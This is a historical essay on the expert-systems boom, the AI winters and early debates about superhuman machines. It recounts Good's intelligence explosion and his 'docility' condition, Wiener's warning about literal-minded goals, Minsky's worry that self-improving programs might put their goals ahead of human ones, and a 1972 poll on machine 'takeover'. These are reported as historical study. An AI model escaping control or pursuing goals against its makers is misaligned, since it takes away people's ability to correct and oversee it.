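# The second AI winter and how researchers framed the risks of advanced machines

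## Expert systems, AI winters and the early argument about machines smarter than people

Funding for artificial intelligence (AI) has risen and fallen with what researchers promised and what their programs could do. An *AI winter* is a period of reduced funding and interest in the field. The best-known one began about 1987, after the collapse of the market for *expert systems*, which are programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists to problems in one narrow field. Many writers call it the second AI winter because they count an earlier one in the 1970s, though at least one historian rejects that count.

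Well before the boom in expert systems, a few mathematicians had argued that machines might surpass people in all intellectual work, and that people might then be unable to control them. Most AI researchers of the 1980s and 1990s did not write about this. There is fair evidence that most of them had stopped discussing such machines some years before the boom began. If so, the second AI winter can't explain their silence, although a common explanation is that after the embarrassment of the 1980s, researchers kept quiet about anything that sounded like more hype.

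### How an expert system works

An expert system has two parts. The *knowledge base* holds the rules. The *inference engine* is a general program that compares the rules with the facts of a case, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions hold, and goes round again until nothing new follows. Suppose a garage wants a program for cars that will not start, and gives it these rules:

1. If the engine does not turn over and the headlights are dim, then the battery is flat.
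2. If the battery is flat and is more than five years old, then the battery is worn out.
3. If the battery is worn out, then the advice is to replace it.
4. If the battery is flat and is five years old or less, then the advice is to recharge it.

A customer reports that the engine does not turn over, that the headlights are dim and that the battery is seven years old. Both conditions of rule 1 hold, so the inference engine adds "the battery is flat" to the facts. That new fact and the battery's age satisfy rule 2, which adds "the battery is worn out". This second new fact satisfies rule 3, and the program prints the advice to replace the battery. Working from facts to conclusions like this is called forward chaining. The inference engine can also use backward chaining, in which it starts from a possible conclusion, finds the rule that would establish it, and prompts the customer only for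 the facts needed by that rule and the rules it depends on. Either way, the program can list the rules it used, so the user can see the reason for the advice.

Suppose a second car's engine does not turn over, its headlights are dim, its battery is two years old, and it stood overnight in a flooded street. Rules 1 and 4 apply, and the program prints the advice to recharge the battery. A mechanic who heard about the flood would hold off, since there is probably water in the electrics and connecting a charger could make things worse. But no rule mentions water, so the flood has no effect on the program's output, and the wrong advice comes with the same tidy chain of reasons as the right advice did for the first car.

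The garage can add a fifth rule about floods, and people built expert systems in roughly the same way. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, describes the work in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column for Communications of the ACM. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed a specialist, wrote candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the rules that led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led much of the early work, claimed that a few hundred carefully chosen rules were enough to match a highly skilled professional. The method's weakness is that it fixes only the mistakes somebody has noticed.

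John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, called such programs "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983), meaning that they are "difficult to extend beyond the scope originally contemplated by their designers". He granted that they often performed impressively within their field, but they lacked knowledge that practically every person has. He argued that if-then rules were part of the problem, because such a rule holds a fact only as part of one specific procedure. A person who knows that two objects often make a noise when they collide can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain a noise or a silence. Rule 1 above contains, in a sense, the fact that a weak battery dims the lights, but the program can use it only to diagnose batteries. It cannot derive advice from it for someone who has to drive home in the dark.

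McCarthy took a real example from Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, Mycin recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. If the user entered that the patient was dead, the program printed "unrecognized response". McCarthy did not make too much of these failures, since a physician would presumably know that the diarrhoea needs its own treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. The harm a brittle program can do therefore depends a good deal on who uses it and how much they trust it.

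### Good's argument

If Mycin was dangerous, it was because it could do so little. The early argument about superhuman machines starts from the opposite case, a machine that isn't limited to one field. Its best-known version comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better ones than itself. Those machines could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was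 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task would, by definition, beat them at designing machines. An intelligence explosion also requires each generation of machines to find the next improvement quickly and at a bearable cost. Good wrote "unquestionably" where he needed an argument for this. He had been a little more careful three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to be content with machines that are very useful for retrieving information and not much more. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

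Good did answer a more practical objection, which B. V. Bowden had raised on British television in 1962. Bowden said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that engineers who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the money, a possibility Bowden's comparison left out.

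The condition of docility assumes a good part of what it is meant to secure. People are supposed to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, but its advice is not worth much unless it is cooperative to begin with. Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he added that the machines would have to be "properly 'motivated'", and that there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He expected people to train the machine partly by reward and punishment, much as they bring up a child, but he mentioned this to explain how it would learn, and docility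 remained a condition.

Good's 1965 paper nevertheless opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good took an existing estimate of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world (at least £100,000 million) and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to contain a very large artificial neural network, which learns from experience, rather than a base of hand-written rules. The failure of expert systems would therefore not be evidence against his argument, though it might well make people less willing to listen to it.

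Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised a related worry in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He warned that a machine will pursue the purpose people gave it, which may not be the one they wanted. He compared such machines to the magic wishes in old stories, which are granted literally and ruin the person who made them.

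Readers of the time were familiar with the fear. Burck (1964) opened *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for the business magazine Fortune, with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. The reasoning behind the fear was scarce, and Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction.

### What researchers expected before 1980

Some of the founders of AI thought machines with the full range of human abilities were a few decades away. Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon said in 1957 that within a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Luke Muehlhauser collected these forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that was studying the risks of advanced AI, and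 traced many of them to their original sources. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973 (Muehlhauser 2016).

He also found that later writers exaggerate it. Simon's much-quoted 1960 prediction that machines would within twenty years be capable of any work a man can do comes from a passage in which he expects people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. The most extreme forecast appeared in Life magazine in 1970, in an article that attributed to Minsky the prediction of a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article is unreliable in other ways, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The great majority of early AI publications gave no date. Good did give dates, but he kept moving them. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he guessed about 1994, give or take ten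 years.

Donald Michie, who worked in the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Nature, 1973). The poll asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the adult human level. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27% of respondents expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that (the total is 101% because of rounding). These forecasts were much more cautious than the quotations from Simon and Minsky. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) pointed out that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong.

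The 1972 poll also included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and very few chose "overwhelming", according to *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, which collects evidence on AI forecasts. Most respondents also thought that success in the field would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. The exact shares do not deserve much weight because the sample was small, Michie published little about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Still, at least a large minority of the computer scientists who answered did not dismiss the risk.

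Researchers also met in June 1972 at the Rockefeller Foundation's villa in Bellagio, Italy, to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence research, according to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023), a historical study of attitudes in the 1970s. McCarthy held that spring that programs more intelligent than people in every way were probably possible, but that nobody could say when they would arrive because some fundamental discoveries were still missing.

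According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something to expect in the medium term, and published predictions became very rare. The histories he used largely agree that this happened because demonstrations that worked on small, simplified problems did not carry over to larger ones, and older researchers realized that their schedule had been far too fast. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. Nils Nilsson, another Stanford researcher, later wrote that AI had shifted its focus during the 1970s from general problem-solving to expert programs, partly because general intelligent systems had turned out to be very hard to build.

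Muehlhauser calls these findings impressions, and he drew them largely from histories by people close to the field. He knows of no expert survey on the subject between 1972 and 2005. Many researchers may have kept the old expectations but stopped publishing them.

### Whether there was a first winter

The retreat roughly coincided with what many accounts call the first AI winter, usually dated 1974 to 1980. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn about the boom then under way, by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. Later writers applied it to the 1970s, citing two main events. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council that opposed funding for ambitious work on machine intelligence. In the same year the US Congress barred ARPA, the defence research agency that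 paid for most American AI, from supporting work without direct military relevance.

Haigh disputes the whole idea in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023). His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, by which time one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books over the decade. The council had commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, and Haigh finds it unclear how far an attack on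 one controversial laboratory affected funding elsewhere.

Society membership measures interest, though, and an AI winter also involves a loss of funding. Haigh does not claim that funding remained steady everywhere. He accepts that any slowdown at ARPA would have hurt MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon most, and he suspects that people from those laboratories wrote memoirs that turned a local shortage into a story about the whole field. He presents his two data sources as a first step. They show that AI did not shrink in the 1970s, but they leave open how badly funding shortages affected the leading laboratories.

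This matters for the later argument about neglect. If Haigh is right, researchers stopped forecasting human-level AI while their field was growing quickly, so a general collapse of AI cannot be why they stopped. But Simon, Minsky and McCarthy, who had made or inspired many of the early forecasts, all worked at the three laboratories where money was tightest. A shortage there could have made the most prominent people in AI careful about what they promised, even while thousands of others were joining the field.

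## The expert-systems boom and the dangers people saw in it, 1980–1987

Spending on AI rose steeply in the early 1980s, and much of the new money went to expert systems. XCON, originally named R1, did more than any other program to persuade companies. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), where it took over the job of turning a customer's requirements for a VAX computer into a set of parts that would work together. Its first release had 480 rules, which fits Feigenbaum's claim that a few hundred were enough to match a professional. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems explained that XCON had cut delivery times by months by removing a long stage of review and testing.

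By DEC's own account, XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. The textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Muehlhauser quotes, gives a similar estimate for XCON alone by 1986, which may well also come from DEC. The task also suited the method unusually well. DEC designed the machines itself, so its staff could in principle list the cases that the rules had to cover, whereas nobody can list everything that might happen to a car or a patient.

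Other companies followed. According to Russell and Norvig, AI grew from a business of a few million dollars in 1980 to one of billions in 1988, and nearly every large American corporation set up an AI group. By then the chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year. The average of $100,000 per system suggests that XCON was quite exceptional. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, costly workstations built to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Peter Hart, who co-founded an expert-systems company in 1983, recalled that a new one seemed to start every week.

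### The national programmes

In 1981 the Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers for knowledge processing, and began it the next year. The plan included work on getting computers to understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum used the project to campaign for public spending in the United States. He warned that Japan would overtake American computing as it had overtaken American makers of televisions and motorcycles, and he called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He also co-founded three companies in the field, so he stood to gain if the government took his advice. Haigh calls the campaign hugely successful.

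ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The programme's three initial applications were a self-driving land vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to help the crew of a combat aircraft, and a battle-management system for an aircraft-carrier group. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, a history of computer scientists who opposed the programme, explain that DARPA's managers chose applications like these partly to satisfy the generals and to justify the money to Congress. The managers themselves wanted a new generation of computing technology, from circuits to software.

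According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the original plan called for programs that could understand speech in real time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 words in a noisy place. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes the plan that DARPA presented to Congress in October 1983, which also raised the possibility of "completely autonomous" land, sea and air vehicles for reconnaissance and attack. These demanding targets rested on the assumption that existing work on expert systems, language and vision was ready for large-scale use as soon as the hardware improved. The early prototype of the land vehicle, which cost $900,000, gave some reason for doubt. A Time reporter found that it confused shadows with logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections.

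Britain launched the Alvey programme, which restored AI funding that the government had withdrawn after the Lighthill report, and Europe set up ESPRIT, a joint research initiative. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, to compete with Japan. The consortium paid for Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to give a program the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. Lenat estimated that writing this knowledge down would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest from books and newspapers.

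### What the sellers promised

Apart from Cyc, most of these projects did not depend on human-level AI, and the companies that bought expert systems mostly wanted tools for particular jobs. Muehlhauser quotes at length from two Fortune articles by the same journalist. The journalist opened the first, in 1982, by writing that genuine intelligence in a computer "would rank in importance with the Industrial Revolution" and asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough. Muehlhauser reads this as a hook, since the rest of the article describes how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The journalist warned of the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that a practical intelligent machine will follow. He expected computer thought to take many more years to rise "above the idiot level".

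By the second article, in 1984, expert systems had become "the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering". The journalist thought that they had no more claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs, and that they would improve on human experts only in a few very specialized applications. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, a Yale professor who worked on language understanding, told him that the systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computing was now cheap.

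Some customers believed expert systems could do more than an attentive manager would have gathered from a business magazine. Schank told a story in 1984 about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies. The developer thought that if you put in everything a person knew, the program would be "just like a person". Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet, and the developer replied that this was what expert systems were. John McDermott had met people with equally grand ideas about computers, but he noticed that the ideas disappeared when he asked about their own work. They did not expect a program to replace them within a week or two, and he often proposed a bigger role for the software than they did.

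Published forecasts of human-level AI were also rare. The collection that Muehlhauser used contains only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's, and had little to do with expert systems. The collection omits Ray Solomonoff's 1985 paper, described below, which also contains dates. He did not reason from expert systems either, and he thought the boom was slowing progress towards general intelligence.

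### The AAAI-84 panel

Many AI researchers worried that the boom would hurt their own field. Patrick Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at MIT, told Fortune in 1982 that he feared "romantic expectations" followed by great disappointment, "as happened before". Two years later the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on this fear at its annual conference in Austin, Texas. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), is the usual source for the early use of the term "AI winter".

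Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the discussion and began with a worst case. He imagined that within five years Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles didn't work, the Fifth Generation would go nowhere, every start-up would fail and the large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Much of this happened within about five years, although McDermott had said he thought neither this scenario nor a milder version very likely. He offered the worst case as a reason for discipline and for educating the public.

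Schank thought the danger came from big business and that the press was irrelevant. Large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, so they staffed them with employees who had read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to produce less than their managers hoped. Company presidents would then complain about AI to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the people at ARPA who understood the research, and AI would lose its government funding too. This could happen even if AI could do the work and the staff were good, provided the work took longer than the managers had assumed.

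Schank was at least as worried about what the boom was doing to research. An ARPA representative had told him that the agency had more money for science than scientists to spend it on, and students were coming to believe that a doctorate meant building another expert system. Schank included himself among those who had promised too much. His colleague Eugene Charniak had warned him against this ten years earlier, and Schank had answered that he could probably deliver what he had promised within ten years. He now admitted that he had not done it and might not manage it in fifty.

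John McDermott, also on the panel, argued that disappointed customers would not walk away. If they received something useful, though less useful than they had hoped, they would become better informed. Someone in the audience then asked for examples of expert systems that had succeeded in practice, apart from R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". McDermott named several. He conceded that he didn't know how much most of them were used or how much money they saved, though he could vouch for a few more at DEC. His argument assumed a steady supply of modest successes, and in 1984 he had little evidence of one. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would last. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut its work on speech understanding in the 1970s, Ohlander put the chances of another such cut at "nil".

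M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science magazine, was the only speaker to spend much time on dangers to anyone outside AI. He had just come from a seminar run by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, where people from many walks of life tried to draw up a "human impact statement" for AI. Minsky is not among the speakers in the transcript, although many accounts put him on the Austin panel. His name comes up because he, like Waldrop, had been a resource person at Asimov's seminar.

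Waldrop was struck by how afraid the participants were. They feared that computers would destroy their privacy and freedom, and that whoever wrote the teaching programs would control what their children thought. They feared being replaced and ending up "out on the street". They also feared that as rigid computers became more powerful, they would become cogs in a faceless machine, with no real control over their own lives. He told the researchers that these fears had some basis and were as strong as the inflated hopes. He advised the community to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue", since the public expected physicists to care about arms control and chemists about toxic waste.

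Waldrop used the word "Frankenstein" for the fear of being superfluous and out of work. He said researchers should think about factory robots, expert advisers, government databases and programs that listen to telephone calls. In each case, people or companies use a machine in ways that hurt other people. His list doesn't include a machine that its makers cannot control. The closest he came was the feeling of helplessness, which he blamed on the rigidity of computers. The speakers after him went back to funding, training and the state of research.

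### Jobs, liability and weapons

Expert systems were sold as a way to replace scarce and expensive experts with a package of rules, so people feared they would cause unemployment. Waldrop predicted that these systems would put people out of work "at least temporarily", and that people would resent losing a career to "some superanimated VisiCalc" (an early spreadsheet program). John McDermott's customers did not expect to lose their own jobs, which shows that a strong general fear of unemployment could still be weak in a particular office. In 1984 there was little evidence about whether expert systems would put people out of work, because so few were in regular use.

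Marshall Willick wrote in 1983 about the legal questions that AI would raise, including liability. Mycin's advice on cholera, from McCarthy's paper of the same year, shows why a court might have found liability hard to decide. If a physician had followed the advice and the patient had died, the fault could have lain with the physician who trusted a narrow program, the specialists who supplied the rules, or the programmers who released it without a warning. Just after the boom, Richard Rosenberg of the University of British Columbia surveyed the field's social issues in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (1988). He looked at how people might misuse existing kinds of program: expert systems, image processing, robotics and language understanding.

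The most organized warning concerned weapons. In 1981 researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started a mailing list about the danger of nuclear war, which led to the founding of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). One of the founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on a computerized air-defence system early in his career. The members disagreed about how to argue. Lucy Suchman kept asking whether they should object that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to focus on technical limits because those were what computer professionals knew about.

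Ornstein, Smith and Suchman applied this approach to Strategic Computing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. Their main argument, as quoted by Finn and DuPont, was that AI systems, "like all computer systems", may act inappropriately in situations that nobody anticipated. They considered this limit fundamental, so they argued that people should not use AI systems to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. McCarthy had made much the same point about brittleness, but the physician in his example could notice that Mycin's advice was incomplete and look elsewhere. An officer with a few minutes to respond to a missile warning may not have time to do that, and a fully autonomous vehicle has nobody aboard to notice a mistake.

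People also act badly in situations they did not anticipate, so the three authors had to assume as well that people cope with surprises better than programs do, or at least fail less catastrophically. This was reasonable for the programs of 1984, which had almost no common sense, but it would not obviously hold for every later machine. Many computer scientists were unconvinced for another reason. They welcomed Strategic Computing because they thought the money could change computer science research for generations, and some of them worked in the same Xerox laboratory as the critics.

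A related dispute concerned the Strategic Defense Initiative, a separate and much more expensive programme that President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983. It was meant to detect and destroy Soviet missiles in flight, with computers directing the response. CPSR argued that the software would be too large and complex to trust and that nobody could test it properly. Programmers normally find errors by running a program, and knowledge engineers refined expert systems the same way. But the first full trial of a missile defence would be a nuclear war, and the enemy could attack in a way the system's designers had not anticipated.

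The computer scientist David Parnas, who did not share all of CPSR's objections to military computing, reached a similar conclusion while serving on an advisory panel for the missile programme. He resigned in 1985, writing that the programme's stated goals "cannot be attained", and went on to write a series of technical reports supporting his position. At the panel's first meetings, he had seen the sums of money "dazzling everyone" and some speakers unable to hide their delight at an endless supply of technical problems. His account gave critics firsthand evidence of the programme's incentives.

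Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) had about 3,100 paying members at its peak in 1988–89. Computer scientists of the 1980s could therefore organize around a catastrophic risk, even when it meant criticizing the agency that funded much of their field. They feared that people would give a machine more authority than its abilities justified, and their argument did not depend on the machine being intelligent.

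### Minsky and Solomonoff on superhuman machines

A few people did write about machines that could do too much. Minsky wrote about them in an afterword, printed in 1984, to Vinge's *True Names*, a science-fiction story in which people and programs fight for control of a worldwide computer network. He argued that programming as people knew it would soon end. Instead of spelling out each step, people would express their intentions through words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He saw three risks in this way of programming.

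The first was self-deception. People like to think they know what they want and only have trouble expressing it. Minsky thought this was wrong, and that the mind has no unmixed wishes at its centre. If he was right, the problem is deeper than Wiener's warning suggested, because people may have no settled purpose to state, in which case a better language for stating it would not help.

The second risk came from letting a machine servant choose its own methods. The more methods it may use, the more ways things can go wrong, and people may not learn that it has misunderstood their goals until it is too late to turn back. A program that may do anything to keep a fleet of cars running could surprise people in many more ways than a garage program that can only print advice about batteries.

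Minsky called the third danger the "ultimate risk". People would be tempted to build goal-achieving programs that made themselves more and more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". They would do so to gain power and to spare themselves the effort of working out their own desires. He wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" would then be enough for the machines to put their goals ahead of ours. He did not explain why so small an accident would do this, and his examples all came from fiction, such as the robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, who protect people from themselves. The argument appeared in the afterword to a science-fiction book, and Good had said that such ideas were usually found in science fiction. Minsky proposed no safeguard, and he spent most of the rest of the afterword on his theory of the human mind. Still, he was one of the best-known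 AI researchers in the world, and he had connected the problem of stating a goal with the problem of self-improving machines.

Solomonoff (1985), who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, estimated how soon AI research would reach a series of milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He considered a general theory of problem solving the main bottleneck and thought it might take anything from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. A machine that could usefully improve itself and a machine that could learn from almost any English text might follow within five or ten years. A machine with roughly human ability in fields such as mathematics and science would come a few years later.

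He blamed the boom for part of the delay, because the commercial success of expert systems had "lured many bright graduate students away" from general theory. He also did not expect that a very large collection of expert systems, which is how he understood the Fifth Generation project, would substitute for that theory. Such systems imitated conscious reasoning, and he suspected that much of human thought was unconscious and worked differently.

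His most original step was to put Good's explosion into equations. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let $R$ be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

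By the first equation, the community grows faster when there is more money or when computing is cheaper. By the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set $A$ at about 0.173, so that with only the human community at work the power a dollar buys doubles every four years. Dividing the second relation by the first gives $dx/dc = Ac/R$, hence $x = 1 + A(c^2-1)/2R$, and putting this back into the first equation leaves

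$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R + \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2}.$$

Here the growth rate of $c$ depends on $c^2$, so $c$ becomes infinite at a definite date, whereas in ordinary exponential growth the rate is proportional to $c$ and $c$ never becomes infinite. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community ($R = 1$), that date is less than five years away. If it buys a tenth as much, the date is about 11 years away, and if it buys a hundredth, about 21.

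Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. From then on, $10 million a year would buy a tenth of the 10,000 machines each year, and his equations would reach infinity around 2036, if the software was ready. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, but he thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely.

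Solomonoff's predicted explosion depends mostly on the second equation, which makes progress in computing proportional to the number of researchers. If that were true, the fall in costs should have sped up as the human community grew, but Solomonoff assumed that costs halved every four years and offered no evidence of a speed-up. Building chip factories and running experiments also take time, however many researchers there are. If each doubling of the community brought much less than a doubling in the rate of progress, the explosion would come later or might not come at all. In an afterthought, Solomonoff added that he might have underestimated the hardware cost by a factor of 3 to 10. On the other hand, he thought one large machine would do far more than an equivalent number of separate minds, since its parts could share everything they knew.

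A scientific community 100 times the present size could do a century's work in a year. Solomonoff asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving within that year. In his view, people had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to decide how to use it. He suggested that the machines could help by explaining each new technology, and that people would be foolish to use any technology the machines could not make them understand. The machines could also predict the results of social policies. Publishing a prediction can make it come true, so several different predictions might be equally accurate, including one in which many people are hurt and another in which nobody is. In such cases, he proposed giving the machine "ethical guidelines" or letting a human intermediary choose which prediction to publish.

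He therefore treated superhuman machines as advisers throughout, and worried that people would misuse their advice. He did not discuss whether the machines would keep taking instructions. Minsky had written about that question a year earlier, but did not estimate when it might matter.

In 1982 Good also suggested that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems that stand in the way of an ethical one, which is circular in the same way as his condition of docility. His suggestion is the only entry between 1977 and 1988 in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic risk from AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list earlier discussions of an intelligence explosion, including just three from the boom years, by Good, Minsky and Solomonoff. The lists share an author, and the timeline records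 only new ideas, so it would leave out people who repeated an older warning. But even if there were several times as many such writers, they were a tiny share of a field with thousands of members, at a time when money was plentiful, before the crash.

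## The fall in funding, sales and press attention, 1987–1999

The boom ended for several reasons at about the same time, and some had little to do with whether AI worked. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. AI researchers valued the programming tools that came with these machines, but companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to a much larger group of customers. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) explains that the specialized machines could not keep up. Soon a general-purpose workstation could do the same work at a far lower cost.

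A company that replaced its Lisp machine with a Sun workstation could in principle keep its expert system. The makers of Lisp machines would therefore probably have failed even if expert systems had done everything their sellers promised. But the hardware makers were among the best-known AI companies, and an investor who had lost money on one of them may not have cared whether the hardware or the software was to blame.

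### Why companies stopped buying expert systems

The software companies Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and the Carnegie Group sold consulting and *shells*, which are expert systems without the rules. The garage program described earlier would become a shell if someone deleted its four rules and kept the inference engine. Most of the cost of an expert system came from interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew, so a customer who bought a shell still had to do the expensive part. According to Senator, customers wanted finished programs for their own line of business, and shells were not a viable product.

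None of the four companies exists today, but the Carnegie Group and Inference lasted until other firms bought them in 1998 and 1999, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019.

Customers who did get an expert system working then had to keep it up to date. Suppose the garage starts to see cars with a new kind of battery that lasts ten years instead of five. Someone changes rule 2 so that a flat battery of the new kind counts as worn out only after ten years, but forgets rule 4, which recommends recharging a flat battery that is five years old or less. When a car comes in with a flat seven-year-old battery of the new kind, neither rule applies, so the program gives no advice. The mistake is easy to spot among four rules, but in a system with hundreds, whoever changes one rule has to know which others it affects.

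Maintaining an expert system usually took a specialist. As Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM, companies had bought these systems to save on experts but found that they needed to hire new ones to maintain them, when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year (a guess), together they would have cost about $6 million, well below the $40 million a year that DEC claimed to save. DuPont's systems saved an average of only $100,000 each, so on the same guess one full-time specialist would have used up everything that one system saved. Expert systems made sense for a company with one very valuable system, or with systems simple enough for their users to maintain on the side, but many companies probably had neither.

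Some systems also saved little because they automated only a small part of the job. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which is such a small part of a doctor's work that even a program that solved it would not have helped much. In large companies, different people may handle the same transaction over several days, as airline staff do with a reservation. The most important software is then the database they share, and an expert system that isn't closely connected to it has limited use.

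Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold both at roughly the same time. Relational databases became standard in business, and Oracle, which sells them, is now among the most successful companies in the world. So academic origins and early doubts do not by themselves cause a technology to fail. Oracle and other database companies later added rule-processing to their products, so the basic technique of expert systems outlasted the companies that specialized in it.

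Many expert systems also stayed in use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use and a North American market of roughly $250 million. Senator puts typical estimates of commercial investment in 1985 alone at around $1 billion. The two figures measure different things, but a large speculative business seems to have shrunk to a modest ordinary one. The council thought the name "expert system" was one of the biggest problems because it implied a certain level of ability, and some users switched to "knowledge-based system".

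### The end of the government programmes

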